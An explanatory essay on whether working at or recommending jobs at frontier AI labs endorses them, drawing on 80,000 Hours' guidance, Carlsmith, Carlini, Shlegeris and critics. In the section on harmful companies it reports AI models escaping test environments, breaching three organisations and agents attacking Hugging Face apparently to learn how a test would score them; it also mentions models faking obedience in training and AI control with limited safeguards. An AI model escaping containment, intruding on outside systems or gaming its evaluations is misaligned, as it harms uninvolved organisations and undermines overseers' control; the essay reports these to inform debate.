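# Whether recommending jobs at frontier AI labs endorses the labs, and what weight the "purity" objection deserves

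## Frontier labs, alignment jobs and the question of taking part

A frontier AI lab (or "lab") is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The name dates from when these were small research groups. They now sell to consumers, businesses and governments. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of September 2026, that Anthropic is preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at two trillion dollars. Unlike other large technology companies, the labs want to build AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do, and some also aim for superintelligence, a system that far surpasses people.

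Many of the people doing this work think it could end in catastrophe, because an AI system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they never gave it, and nobody could then stop it. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend and not pursue harmful aims of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he concedes that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. NDTV reports in *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at 10 to 25%.

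NDTV lists the common reasons people who believe this still work at a lab: the benefits may be worth the risk, nobody can learn from a distance how to make dangerous AI safe, and if careful people don't build it, someone less careful will. Safety researchers rely mostly on the last two. A lab also gives them stronger models to study, more computing power and more expert colleagues than they would find elsewhere. Another reason is that worry about AI helped to create some of these companies. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI staff who left in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety.

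People who agree that AI is dangerous can still make different choices about working at a lab. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data), resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that others had left labs with similar warnings, but that this time senior staff who had not left endorsed the warning. The two men's jobs also differed, as Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safe. A person could think both made the right choice, or that Hubinger should have resigned too.

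### The jobs

Jobs at a lab can have very different effects. An alignment researcher might test whether a model pretends to obey during training, or try to work out from its internal activity how it reached an answer. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Risk-policy staff write and apply the company's rules on which dangers to test for before a release and what to do if the tests find them. These are all safety roles, meaning jobs aimed directly at reducing serious harm from AI.

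A capabilities role is one whose main effect is to make models more powerful or the company more successful. The clearest example is model training, which includes work on larger training runs, better architectures and more efficient use of chips. Sales also counts, because revenue and investment pay for the next model. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide by 80,000 Hours revised in 2024, puts marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations in the same group. 80,000 Hours worries that such roles bring forward the date at which very powerful AI exists, leaving less time to make it safe. It judges that the great majority of lab jobs have this effect.

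The line between the two groups is blurry in places. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research but also made chatbots marketable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help to write the document that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should think and behave. The role's aim is safety, but a well-behaved Claude is presumably also easier to sell. People can also move from one group to the other. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for something else.

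Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a sense of proportion. It counts the jobs advertised on the labs' hiring pages in early March 2026. "Go-to-market" is the industry's term for sales and related jobs.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
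| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Go-to-market | 31% (17% a year earlier) | 28% (18% a year earlier) |
| Of which: helping customers adopt AI | 11% (5% a year earlier) | 17% (11% a year earlier) |

OpenAI had four sales openings for every research opening, and Anthropic had about five for every two. These figures count vacancies, not current staff, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Denain and Hutcheson also combine alignment and capabilities research in a single number, so the table doesn't show what share of openings are alignment jobs. Still, someone who joins "a lab" without caring which job they get is more likely to end up in sales than in research.

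### The people in the dispute

The candidates are mostly engineers, researchers and policy specialists who already take AI risk seriously and want to reduce it through their careers. Some are students, and others, like Carlsmith, have written about the risk for years and know the objections to lab work better than most people who raise them.

Lab employees hold differing views. After Coxon resigned, some workers at the leading labs began urging their executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist, according to Isaac and Conger's *New York Times* article *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said in public what colleagues were already telling each other.

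The career adviser mentioned most often is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers by how much good they can do. It publishes guides, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board that lists selected roles at labs. It has steadily shifted its focus towards AI. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to Anthropic that may matter to readers weighing its advice. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too.

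80,000 Hours is still willing to criticise the labs. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, one of its podcast hosts, attacked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by name and called for more people to hold them to account, including staff who object loudly or quit. An organisation can evidently send people to a company and campaign against that company's conduct in the same year, though the critics dispute, among other things, whether it can do both sincerely.

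The outside critics differ over how much they would rule out. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes working at a frontier lab in any role, including safety. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, takes the same position, and in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) she told people already at the labs to quit. Milder critics object only to certain companies, or accept alignment jobs but reject taking a capabilities job to build a CV. In 2024, people argued publicly over whether 80,000 Hours should drop OpenAI from its job board, and some who wanted it dropped still accepted that particular people might do good there.

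### Three questions that people run together

That last position can look inconsistent, and it isn't. The dispute contains three questions, and a person can answer them differently.

*May I work there?* concerns one person and one role. The candidate can find out who would manage her, what the team has published and what she would do if she turned the offer down. She also has some idea of how stubborn she is. If she finds she has misjudged the lab, she can leave.

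The question *May I advise others to work there?* concerns people the adviser mostly never meets. Someone running a job board cannot tell which readers will keep their own judgment and which will adopt their colleagues' opinions within a year, or which will do alignment research and which will end up in product work. The adviser is choosing a policy for a whole readership, and a policy can be bad even when some of the individual choices it leads to are good. But an adviser can also be uncertain and still favor recommending some of these jobs. In the first version of its guide, in 2023, 80,000 Hours said it was unsure how its own framework for harmful jobs applied to work that advances AI capabilities, but guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend such work.

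Whether recommending a job endorses the employer depends on what the recommendation expresses. Endorsing an organisation means expressing approval of it, or vouching for it so that others may rely on one's word. Someone who urges a good nurse to work in a badly run prison has not praised the prison. But a list of jobs from an organisation known for finding careers that do good may lend that organisation's good name to every employer on the list, despite any disclaimer. A candidate faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Carlsmith worried that his joining Anthropic would lead people to trust the company too much, and he wrote his essay partly to explain how much approval his choice expressed.

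A lot of the argument goes wrong by treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. A critic may say that a lab is reckless and conclude that nobody should advertise its jobs, but recklessness could equally be a reason to want better security staff there. A defender may reply that listing a job does not endorse the employer. That could well be true, but the listing could still do harm.

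### Three ways of reasoning about one offer

Suppose an engineer who fears an AI catastrophe has an offer to do alignment research at a frontier lab. She can think it over in at least three ways. Philosophers treat these as rival accounts of ethics, but most people mix them.

Consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its results, so a candidate compares the world in which she accepts the job with the world in which she declines it, and chooses the better one. The difference between the two is her counterfactual impact, which depends partly on who would get the job instead and what she would otherwise do with her time. Carlsmith suggests starting from the assumption that she will strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so that joining a harmful one does harm by default, and then asking whether the particular job would do enough good to outweigh that harm.

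Deontological reasoning holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better result. Here she asks whether accepting would break a duty, such as the duty not to help impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. She might decide that it would and decline, even if she believes the world would be slightly safer with her inside. The 80,000 Hours guide mostly weighs effects, but 80,000 Hours grants a similar point, that if a job is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

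Someone reasoning from virtue asks what an honest and courageous person would do with the offer, and how years in the job would change her character. Antonin, a software engineer, reads Coxon's resignation this way. In his post, he emphasizes that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company vested, and he treats refusing as what good engineers do.

None of these ways of thinking determines whether the engineer should take the job. She could refuse on consequentialist grounds if she thinks lab safety work mainly helps the company keep building, or accept on grounds of character if she thinks a brave person goes where the danger is. Even a strongly deontological objection to the company does not by itself rule out working there. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, but he still took a job at a lab. He thinks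 that what the company may do and what he may do inside it are separate matters, and his intuition is that at least some of the safety staff he knows at labs are acting rightly by both consequentialist and deontological standards.

### The word "purity"

People who defend lab jobs sometimes say that those who refuse them care more about keeping their hands clean than about the danger. The word "purity" is used mostly by these defenders. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that parts of the AI safety community have been "overly purist/deontological/fastidious" about safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he adds that there are arguments on both sides. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says that many people think working at an AI company is "just inherently unethical". He responds by disputing their picture of the race between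 labs, which would not answer someone whose objection did not depend on the race.

The best-known objectors mostly don't make the purity objection. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues almost entirely from effects: labs use most alignment findings in their next product, new recruits have no influence, and policy work would achieve more. Elmore sounds more absolute when she talks about corruption and selling out. But her objection isn't that the work is wrong in itself, since she says that in 2016 she thought it right, on balance, to put safety people into OpenAI, and that she changed her mind after ChatGPT, once the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other.

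We can sort most of these cases by asking whether the objector would still refuse, or still tell others to refuse, if convinced that one more careful person inside the lab would make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who would still refuse holds the purity objection in the strict sense, that one should not join or recommend a lab because taking part in it is wrong, whatever difference one's presence makes. Otherwise, the disagreement with the defenders is about facts. The view closest to this strict objection in 80,000 Hours' guide, which the guide attributes to unnamed others, is that nobody should ever do work that accelerates AI while there is no plan to make it safe. That rule forbids a kind of work rather than an employer, and it might let the engineer take a job guarding the weights.

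## The case for taking some lab jobs and recommending them

Protecting model weights from theft is the easiest lab job to defend. Someone who steals a model can run it without its makers' restrictions, and the theft is just as dangerous if the makers were careless. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good regardless of how responsible the company is, while the value of a communications job depends heavily on the company. Better security also helps the lab commercially by protecting its trade secrets, but someone who thinks the lab is reckless can still want its models secured.

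People who defend lab jobs think several other jobs also reduce the danger from inside a company that may be adding to it overall. They have to show that a particular person in a particular job can do something useful there that she couldn't do as well from outside, but they don't have to claim that the labs are good.

### What insiders can do

One advantage of a lab job is access to the newest models and the computing power to run experiments on them. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic to continue his research on how attackers can make AI systems misbehave. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit, which had several potential funders, or applying for a university post. He chose a lab mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before release. An outsider who finds a flaw after release can only report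 it and hope the lab fixes it.

The value of the access depends on the employer. Carlini left DeepMind because its leadership had made it hard to publish security research, and he says he got his papers out only by forcing them through regardless of the rules. Before joining Anthropic, he spent more than twenty hours questioning people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, and came away fairly confident that the company treats safety findings as something to share. He admits that he received assurances someone else might not get, and a new graduate probably can't bargain for the same ones.

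A second advantage is that insiders can put safety methods into use. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on 80,000 Hours' forum post about its guide that the labs have to use safety work for it to matter, and that researchers learn a lot from seeing it in use. He was replying to another commenter, Yonatan Cale, who had suggested that safety researchers keep their results from the labs because much of what passes for safety work also improves the product. Nanda thought a group that worked in secret and unveiled its plan at the last minute was very unlikely to succeed.

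Nanda accepts that most good safety work makes models more capable in some sense, since an honest model is also more useful. He would therefore ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. That seems like the right question, but the people best placed to answer it usually want to do the project. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance, but adds that people disagree sharply about which research has done so. Nanda's argument also doesn't settle where the people who invent safety methods should work, since someone inside a lab has to adopt a method but an academic could invent it.

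Company policy is a third route. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, apparently influenced by Anthropic's. If that's right, the few people who draft such a policy can affect companies they don't work for. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in 80,000 Hours' ranking of careers, partly because such posts inside AI organisations could matter so much. 80,000 Hours also warns that governance staff at a lab have a conflict of interest, because they help to shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

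Writing policy as one's job is different from doing another job and hoping to persuade the company to change. 80,000 Hours says that complaining, whistleblowing or resigning often won't make a difference and could backfire, and that wanting to influence the culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. Yanni Kyriacos, another commenter on 80,000 Hours' post, described taking on a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23. He won and quit as soon as the investigation ended. He told readers to be very careful about assuming they are suited to this sort of thing.

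The last advantage is experience that a person can use later. 80,000 Hours calls this career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) and thinks that, for many people, labs offer some of the best career capital for work on AI safety. Early in a career, it may matter more than anything the person achieves in the job. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page partly for people already at the labs, tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Two of its examples are Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential forecast. Both examples show that lab experience can be valuable elsewhere, but not how many people meant to leave with it and stayed.

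Career capital is also the weakest of these reasons, because someone can give it for taking almost any job, including one that makes models more powerful. One expert, quoted anonymously by 80,000 Hours, argued for taking such jobs. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the expert reasoned that one more person adds about a six-thousandth to capabilities work and could learn things worth far more to safety. But most of those authors were presumably not building frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were advancing AI capabilities in actively dangerous ways. If there are a thousand such people, the newcomer's share is six times what the expert calculated.

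Mowshowitz accepts part of the case, though he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to take a capabilities job at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital. In the same answer, which Cale copied into the comments on 80,000 Hours' post, he said that safety work at a lab was very reasonable if one had checked that the work was real and wouldn't end up advancing capabilities. 80,000 Hours is wary of the career-capital argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't want to say that the argument is never right.

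### 80,000 Hours' position

80,000 Hours' guide opens with the recommendation "it's complicated". The organisation thinks that a lab job is the best thing some of its readers could do, and that some lab jobs might be extremely harmful. It favours research and engineering on alignment and related problems, information security, some governance research and advocacy, and designing policies for releasing models safely. It guesses that some supporting jobs are often helpful too, such as an operations post that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. It tells readers to avoid capabilities research, and business jobs such as sales and fundraising, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

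This reflects a rule of thumb that people should not do work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) while nobody has figured out how to make such AI safe. 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" and thinks it settles many cases, but not all. Some capabilities work speeds up progress much less than other work. Training larger models on more data probably contributes most, while adapting a finished model for a particular use contributes less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

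Two other exceptions, if read loosely, could justify almost any job in model training. The first is the hardware overhang. If researchers slow down now while the world keeps making chips, they may later have so much unused computing power that progress comes suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. The second is that a careful company might keep less careful ones out of the lead. 80,000 Hours says the second exception requires that an unusually responsible company exist. On the first, it notes that OpenAI has used a similar argument while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to expand computing power, which would make an overhang worse.

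The guide also sets conditions for the candidate. She should understand the risks very well, question what she is told, be able to afford to leave, and be less swayed by money and social pressure than most people. After she joins, 80,000 Hours wants her to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and to notice if her job changes into something she wouldn't have accepted. She should judge the employer by its spending and deals, because the staff she'll meet are mostly people who already believe in the company.

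### How the advice changed

The June 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* reached the same verdict in a friendlier tone. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite it because the past year's events had made the organisation more concerned about working for the labs. OpenAI's board had fired Altman, who then returned and replaced the board, and senior safety staff had later resigned, citing a lack of support. The new version came out in August 2024.

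| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to reduce risk | "Many roles" have high potential | "Some roles" have high potential |
| The companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | Some are probably much more responsible than others, and OpenAI raises particular concerns |
| Capabilities roles | Many, especially junior ones, will not be harmful | The great majority of all lab jobs probably speed up AI |
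| Changing the company from inside | One of the main advantages | At most a bonus |
| Pressure on the employee's views | A caution in the text | One of the main drawbacks, with money added to social pressure |

80,000 Hours already thought in 2023 that advancing capabilities in general was probably harmful, and the opening summary of the 2024 version still says that "many" lab jobs could be, or lead to, highly effective ways of preventing a catastrophe. The largest change is how much the reader has to trust the employer. 80,000 Hours found it plausible in 2023 that all three leading companies were balancing success and caution well. The 2024 version relies much more on jobs that would do good even if the companies weren't.

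As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours still gave August 2024 as the date of the guide's last substantial update, although it had added a few things since, including OpenAI's 2025 legal struggle over control by its nonprofit. When 80,000 Hours announced in July 2026 that it would narrow its job board, it cited faster AI progress than expected, but the change concerned jobs in other fields. Readers of the guide therefore get general advice that may still be sound and a two-year-old picture of the companies. 80,000 Hours warns that the guide could go out of date quickly.

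### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 with very little confidence in the industry. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing that catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could for aligning a superintelligence, which is, in brief, to get lucky or to get weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time. He considers this plan nowhere near good enough, and he thinks no lab, including Anthropic, has an adequate one.

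He also doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. The only defence he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway. He would like governments and companies to coordinate so that nobody builds it until people understand far better how to make it safe. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own while others continue, and still less that nobody worried about AI should work there.

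His positive reasons are partly personal. He thought his background in philosophy suited him unusually well to help design Claude's character, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they really work. One objection to the job itself is that the worst danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying.

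He also thinks that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. A leading lab can publish alignment research on the newest models, show the public alarming behaviour it finds in them and support regulation with unusual authority, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple its business. That seems to me a large concession, since a public warning or a halt would probably matter most when it hurt the business most.

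None of this settles the matter for him, because one person's work can counter a company's overall effect. He has the intuition that some lab safety staff are acting rightly, including people he knows at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He doesn't try to prove it, so readers who don't share the intuition will need another argument.

Some critics would prefer that everyone who worries about AI work on restraining the labs from outside. Carlsmith answers that restraint gives people more time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that people inside the labs can also help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. He has less to say in response to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. He calls it a real concern and accepts that he is making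 it worse.

He negotiated over what he could say. Anthropic has to approve his public writing about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he finds he can't write as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### Ten people at a careless company

Carlsmith chose the lab he trusts most. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers a company that deserves much less trust. It occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own systems will turn against it, though ten of its employees do. They have a small budget and little influence, so they can only use safeguards that are cheap and don't get in their colleagues' way. Shlegeris says they need to make it easier for the company to let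 them continue than to fire them.

Shlegeris thinks even ten safety staff at an AI company could reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful: "Ten is much better than zero." They could gather evidence of danger or use methods that outside researchers had developed for them. When safety staff at a company with very few of them ask him whether to leave, he usually advises them to stay, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to adopt sensible safeguards that one more adds much less.

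Several people who commented on *Ten people on the inside* thought its scenario was too hopeful. Shlegeris had imagined the ten controlling about 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter drawing on experience at Google guessed 0.3%, though he thought useful research was possible even on that budget. He also said that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work, and he doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. Someone defending the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need a degree of political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. The company might also decide that safety people are troublesome and stop hiring them.

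Shlegeris's advice is in tension with 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb that it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to address them. Someone might join a lab because it will listen or because nobody else there cares about the risks, and which reason matters more depends on the job. Someone who protects model weights needs fairly little goodwill from the leadership, whereas someone who drafts policy or wants to publish bad news needs a lot. A careless company could therefore be a good place for the first person but a waste of the second person's time.

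### What has to be true

For any of these people, the case holds only if the job does more good than harm, counting the help it gives the company. That is most plausible for jobs in security and in putting known safeguards into use. It is less certain for alignment research that also improves the product. For capabilities jobs, the case usually depends on trusting the company.

The case also requires that there be no better job elsewhere, which is harder to show than it used to be. 80,000 Hours says there are now many more promising openings at government institutes, think tanks, academic groups and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. Government institutes can't match the labs' pay, so they find it harder to recruit, and each additional good candidate may be more valuable to them. Carlini says he preferred a lab to his alternatives because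 he is better at technical work than at advising others, and because he could leave a lab after two months without wasting donors' money. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he doesn't share the details of that comparison.

The case is weakest where it relies on the employee to stay honest. She has to notice when the job stops doing good, and then give up her salary and colleagues. 80,000 Hours knows of people who stayed longer than they thought they should because the pay made it hard to leave. The remedies it suggests mostly depend on the employee's own judgment, which the job could distort. Outside friends help, but she chooses them and decides whether to listen to them.

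An adviser has this problem with every reader at once. Suppose ten people take safety roles on her recommendation and two of them later move into capabilities work. If a capabilities job does as much harm as a safety job does good, her advice has done good overall. If it does five times as much harm, the harm from those two outweighs the good from the other eight. The share who switch and the relative harm are both guesses, and an adviser who can't estimate them has reason to recommend particular jobs to people she has talked to and to be more careful about encouraging a large audience. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' post worried that readers would apply the warnings to everyone except themselves. He suggested keeping "it's complicated" and adding that the organisation wouldn't recommend a lab to 95% of the people who could get a job at one.

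## The case that joining strengthens a harmful company

One essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum opposes working at AI labs in any role, and always tells software engineers who ask about lab jobs not to take them. The essayist writes that signing up to assist capabilities research is very probably "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", but admires some of the labs' safety research and would like to see more of it. The objection rests on predictions about what labs will do with a recruit's work and what she could achieve elsewhere, rather than on a moral rule, so someone with the same values but different predictions could take the job.

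### The argument in four premises

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Labs mainly produce research that makes AI models more capable, which brings superhuman AI closer.
2. No lab is on track to make such AI safe, and none would notice that it was failing and stop.
3. One more safety researcher won't change this, because commercial pressure shapes both what she works on and how the company uses it.
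4. Her best findings may never leave the company, since she may have signed an agreement not to share them.

If all four claims are true, an alignment researcher who joins a lab gives a dangerous company some help and improves safety very little. The essayist would rather she worked on policy or technical governance, preparing proposals for when governments are ready to act. Failing that, she could join an independent research group such as Redwood Research.

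Events in 2026 made it more plausible that labs impose risks on other people. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar announcements that summer, about a week apart: their models had escaped testing environments and entered real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

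Neither incident came close to the catastrophe the essayist fears. But the victims never agreed to take part in a test, and a company that can't contain today's models gives outsiders little reason to trust it with more capable ones. A defender of lab jobs could argue that the incidents are a reason to join, because somebody has to build better containment and much of that work has to happen inside the company. Both labs also paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, so they can notice a failure and pause some work in response. But the essayist wants a lab to go much further and stop making its models more capable until it understands them.

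### How hard is alignment?

Most of the argument depends on the claim that no lab is on track, which is disputed among people who take the danger equally seriously. One defender of lab work, replying to the essay, thought that labs had already aligned their models better than anyone would have imagined ten years ago. He expected further success to come from ordinary machine-learning work, in which researchers watch how training affects a model's behaviour and adjust the training of the next one. On that view, labs are the best place to do this work because they have the models and the computers.

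Critics replied that users can still talk today's chatbots out of their restrictions, and that stronger systems will need much stronger safeguards. The essayist believes that humanity could eventually write a manual of reliable alignment methods, which even a lab without alignment researchers could follow. But the essayist considers it suicidal to make models more powerful before the manual exists, and expects that a handful of alignment researchers working next to the people who build the models won't finish it in time.

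The defender in the discussion said that raising a lab's chance of success from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. His opponent asked him to suppose that alignment researchers at nonprofits, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem. A recruit who helps the lab may also speed up AI and leave the nonprofits less time. The opponent calculated that the recruit does net harm if she lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

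That figure follows if either group's success would be enough and the two are independent. The recruit's help then matters only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time, so it adds 20% of 0.01 points, or 0.002, to the overall chance of success. The harm she does to the nonprofits matters only if the lab fails, which happens 80% of the time, so it subtracts 80% of 0.0025 points, which is also 0.002. If the nonprofits had a 10% chance instead, the break-even point would rise to about 0.011 points, so she could reduce their chance by more than four times as much and still do more good than harm.

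Neither of them estimated how much one recruit speeds up AI, and the calculation assumes that labs would use what the nonprofits discovered. Still, it shows that the advice to stay away depends heavily on the nonprofits having a much better chance of solving alignment than the labs. The defender complained that critics present their advice as common sense for anyone who worries about extinction, when it rests on a controversial belief that labs will fail at alignment and nonprofits could succeed. That complaint seems fair, because many people who fear AI don't hold that belief. An adviser who does should explain it to them before telling them to refuse a job.

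### What the company gets from safety work

A researcher who does no capabilities work may still help the company grow. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Critics call this safetywashing, which means using safety work or language to make a company look more careful than it is. Even sincere work can have this effect, since an honest paper about what goes on inside a model might persuade a hesitant engineer to take a job in model training.

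Ellen also thought competition would lead managers to move safety staff into work they had not agreed to do. The evidence for this was weak, since it included a rumour about Google DeepMind that Ellen had heard through at least two other people and could not confirm.

There is better evidence that alignment research has produced things to sell. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, traced the history partly from memory in *What just happened?* (2026). Several alignment researchers at OpenAI wanted to find ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than people are, and started with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

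Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, presenting it as alignment research on the grounds that being able to check facts would make a model more honest. A researcher from that period later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early research on human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had about the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of human feedback. Ngo doubts this because raters strongly preferred the model that had learned from feedback.

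Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise very capable AI systems, accepted much of this history in his reply to Ngo. He wrote that many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will more or less inevitably make AI easier to sell. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero instead of examining them. Today's models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't. People can also monitor much of their reasoning, because the models write it out in ordinary language. Marks thinks safety work has improved the situation in several of these ways, though he agrees with Ngo that some of what went well was luck.

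Marks's experience partly supports the worry about secrecy. He publishes less than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to fight colleagues to release it. He would like a rule requiring labs to spend substantial computing power on research they publish. Until there is one, a candidate can't assume that a discovery at one lab will reach the others, and someone who joins mainly to do research for the whole field should ask about publication before she signs.

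### Can one person be too small to help but large enough to harm?

If one more researcher is too insignificant to make a lab safer, she may also be too insignificant to make it more dangerous. The essayist points out that defenders of joining tend to make the opposite mistake, saying that someone else would have done the harmful part of the job anyway but that nobody else would have done the good part. Anyone who counts the good and the harm differently has to explain why.

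The essayist argues that the company decides what happens to her work. If a result could improve both safety and the product, the lab will use it for the product, whatever she intended. This is plausible for research on making models follow instructions. It is much less plausible for protecting model weights, which has no obvious use in making models more capable. The essay barely discusses security jobs, though its answer applies to them too.

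Some candidates hope to be useful in another way, by blowing the whistle if they see something alarming. The essayist gives three reasons to doubt this plan. Labs will share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out, so a new recruit adds little. She can probably blow the whistle only once, because even if the law stops the company from firing her, it can move her away from important work. And the evidence may never be clear to outsiders, so she might wait for better proof until it is too late.

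Ellen is more hopeful about whistleblowing, but mainly by existing employees now. For instance, they could reveal which copyrighted works a company used to train its models, and publishers could use that evidence in court. This doesn't require waiting for a single dramatic warning, although a copyright lawsuit may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Marks shares some of the critics' doubts about influence, and he agrees with the essayist that one new employee won't force a lab to change. He thinks placing safety-minded people in labs to apply political pressure is a weak plan, partly because he expects employees to lose influence as AI does more of the research. He adds that Anthropic already has many people in capabilities jobs who care about safety. He still recommends jobs on lab safety teams, as well as at government institutes and independent groups, because he thinks good evidence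 of danger matters more than pressure.

### Why case-by-case reasoning is easy to exploit

Ngo objects more generally to the way people justify lab jobs. The future could go in many different ways, and almost any job turns out to have helped in some of them. A candidate who wants the salary, the status or the feeling of doing something important can concentrate on those futures without lying to anyone. Ngo includes himself in this, and says that being close to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

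The problem gets worse when a whole field reasons like this. Christiano's research on human feedback was meant to produce better ways to supervise powerful AI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that such research needed stronger language models, which helped to justify building them. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed that decision internally. Each step had a safety argument, and OpenAI ended up building much larger models. Researchers who accept such arguments have trouble telling a sincere colleague from one who wanted to build larger models anyway.

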